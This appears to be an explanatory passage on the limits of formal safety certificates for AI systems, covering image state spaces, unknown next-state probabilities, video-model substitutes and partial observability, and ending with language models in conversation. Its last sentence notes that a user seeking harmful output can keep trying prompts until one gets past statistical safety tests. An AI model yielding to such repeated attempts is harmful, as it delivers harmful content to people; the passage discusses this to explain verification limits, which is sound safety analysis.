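A grayscale image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 variables, and splitting the range of each in two would make 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ cells. Even with unlimited computing power, a verifier would still need to be given the probability of every possible next image, because the supersolution test uses the expected value of u at the next state. Engineers can write accepted equations for a pendulum, but no such equations exist for what a car's camera will see next. Abate notes that AI modules inside a larger system are typically known only by their inputs and outputs.

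A trained video model could supply the missing probabilities, and a certificate would then be valid for the video model. Its validity on real roads would depend on how well the video model predicts dangerous situations, which are usually rare in its training data. A single image also does not show how fast anything is moving, so it is not a complete state. The first open problem Ma and colleagues list for their method is its assumption that the state is fully observable.

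When a language model writes a single response, the transitions are known exactly. But once a user replies or a tool returns a web page, the next state depends on people and systems for which there is no agreed model. There is also no agreed formula for which texts are harmful. Statistical tests are still possible, but a user trying to get a harmful answer does not draw prompts from the test distribution and may keep trying until one works.
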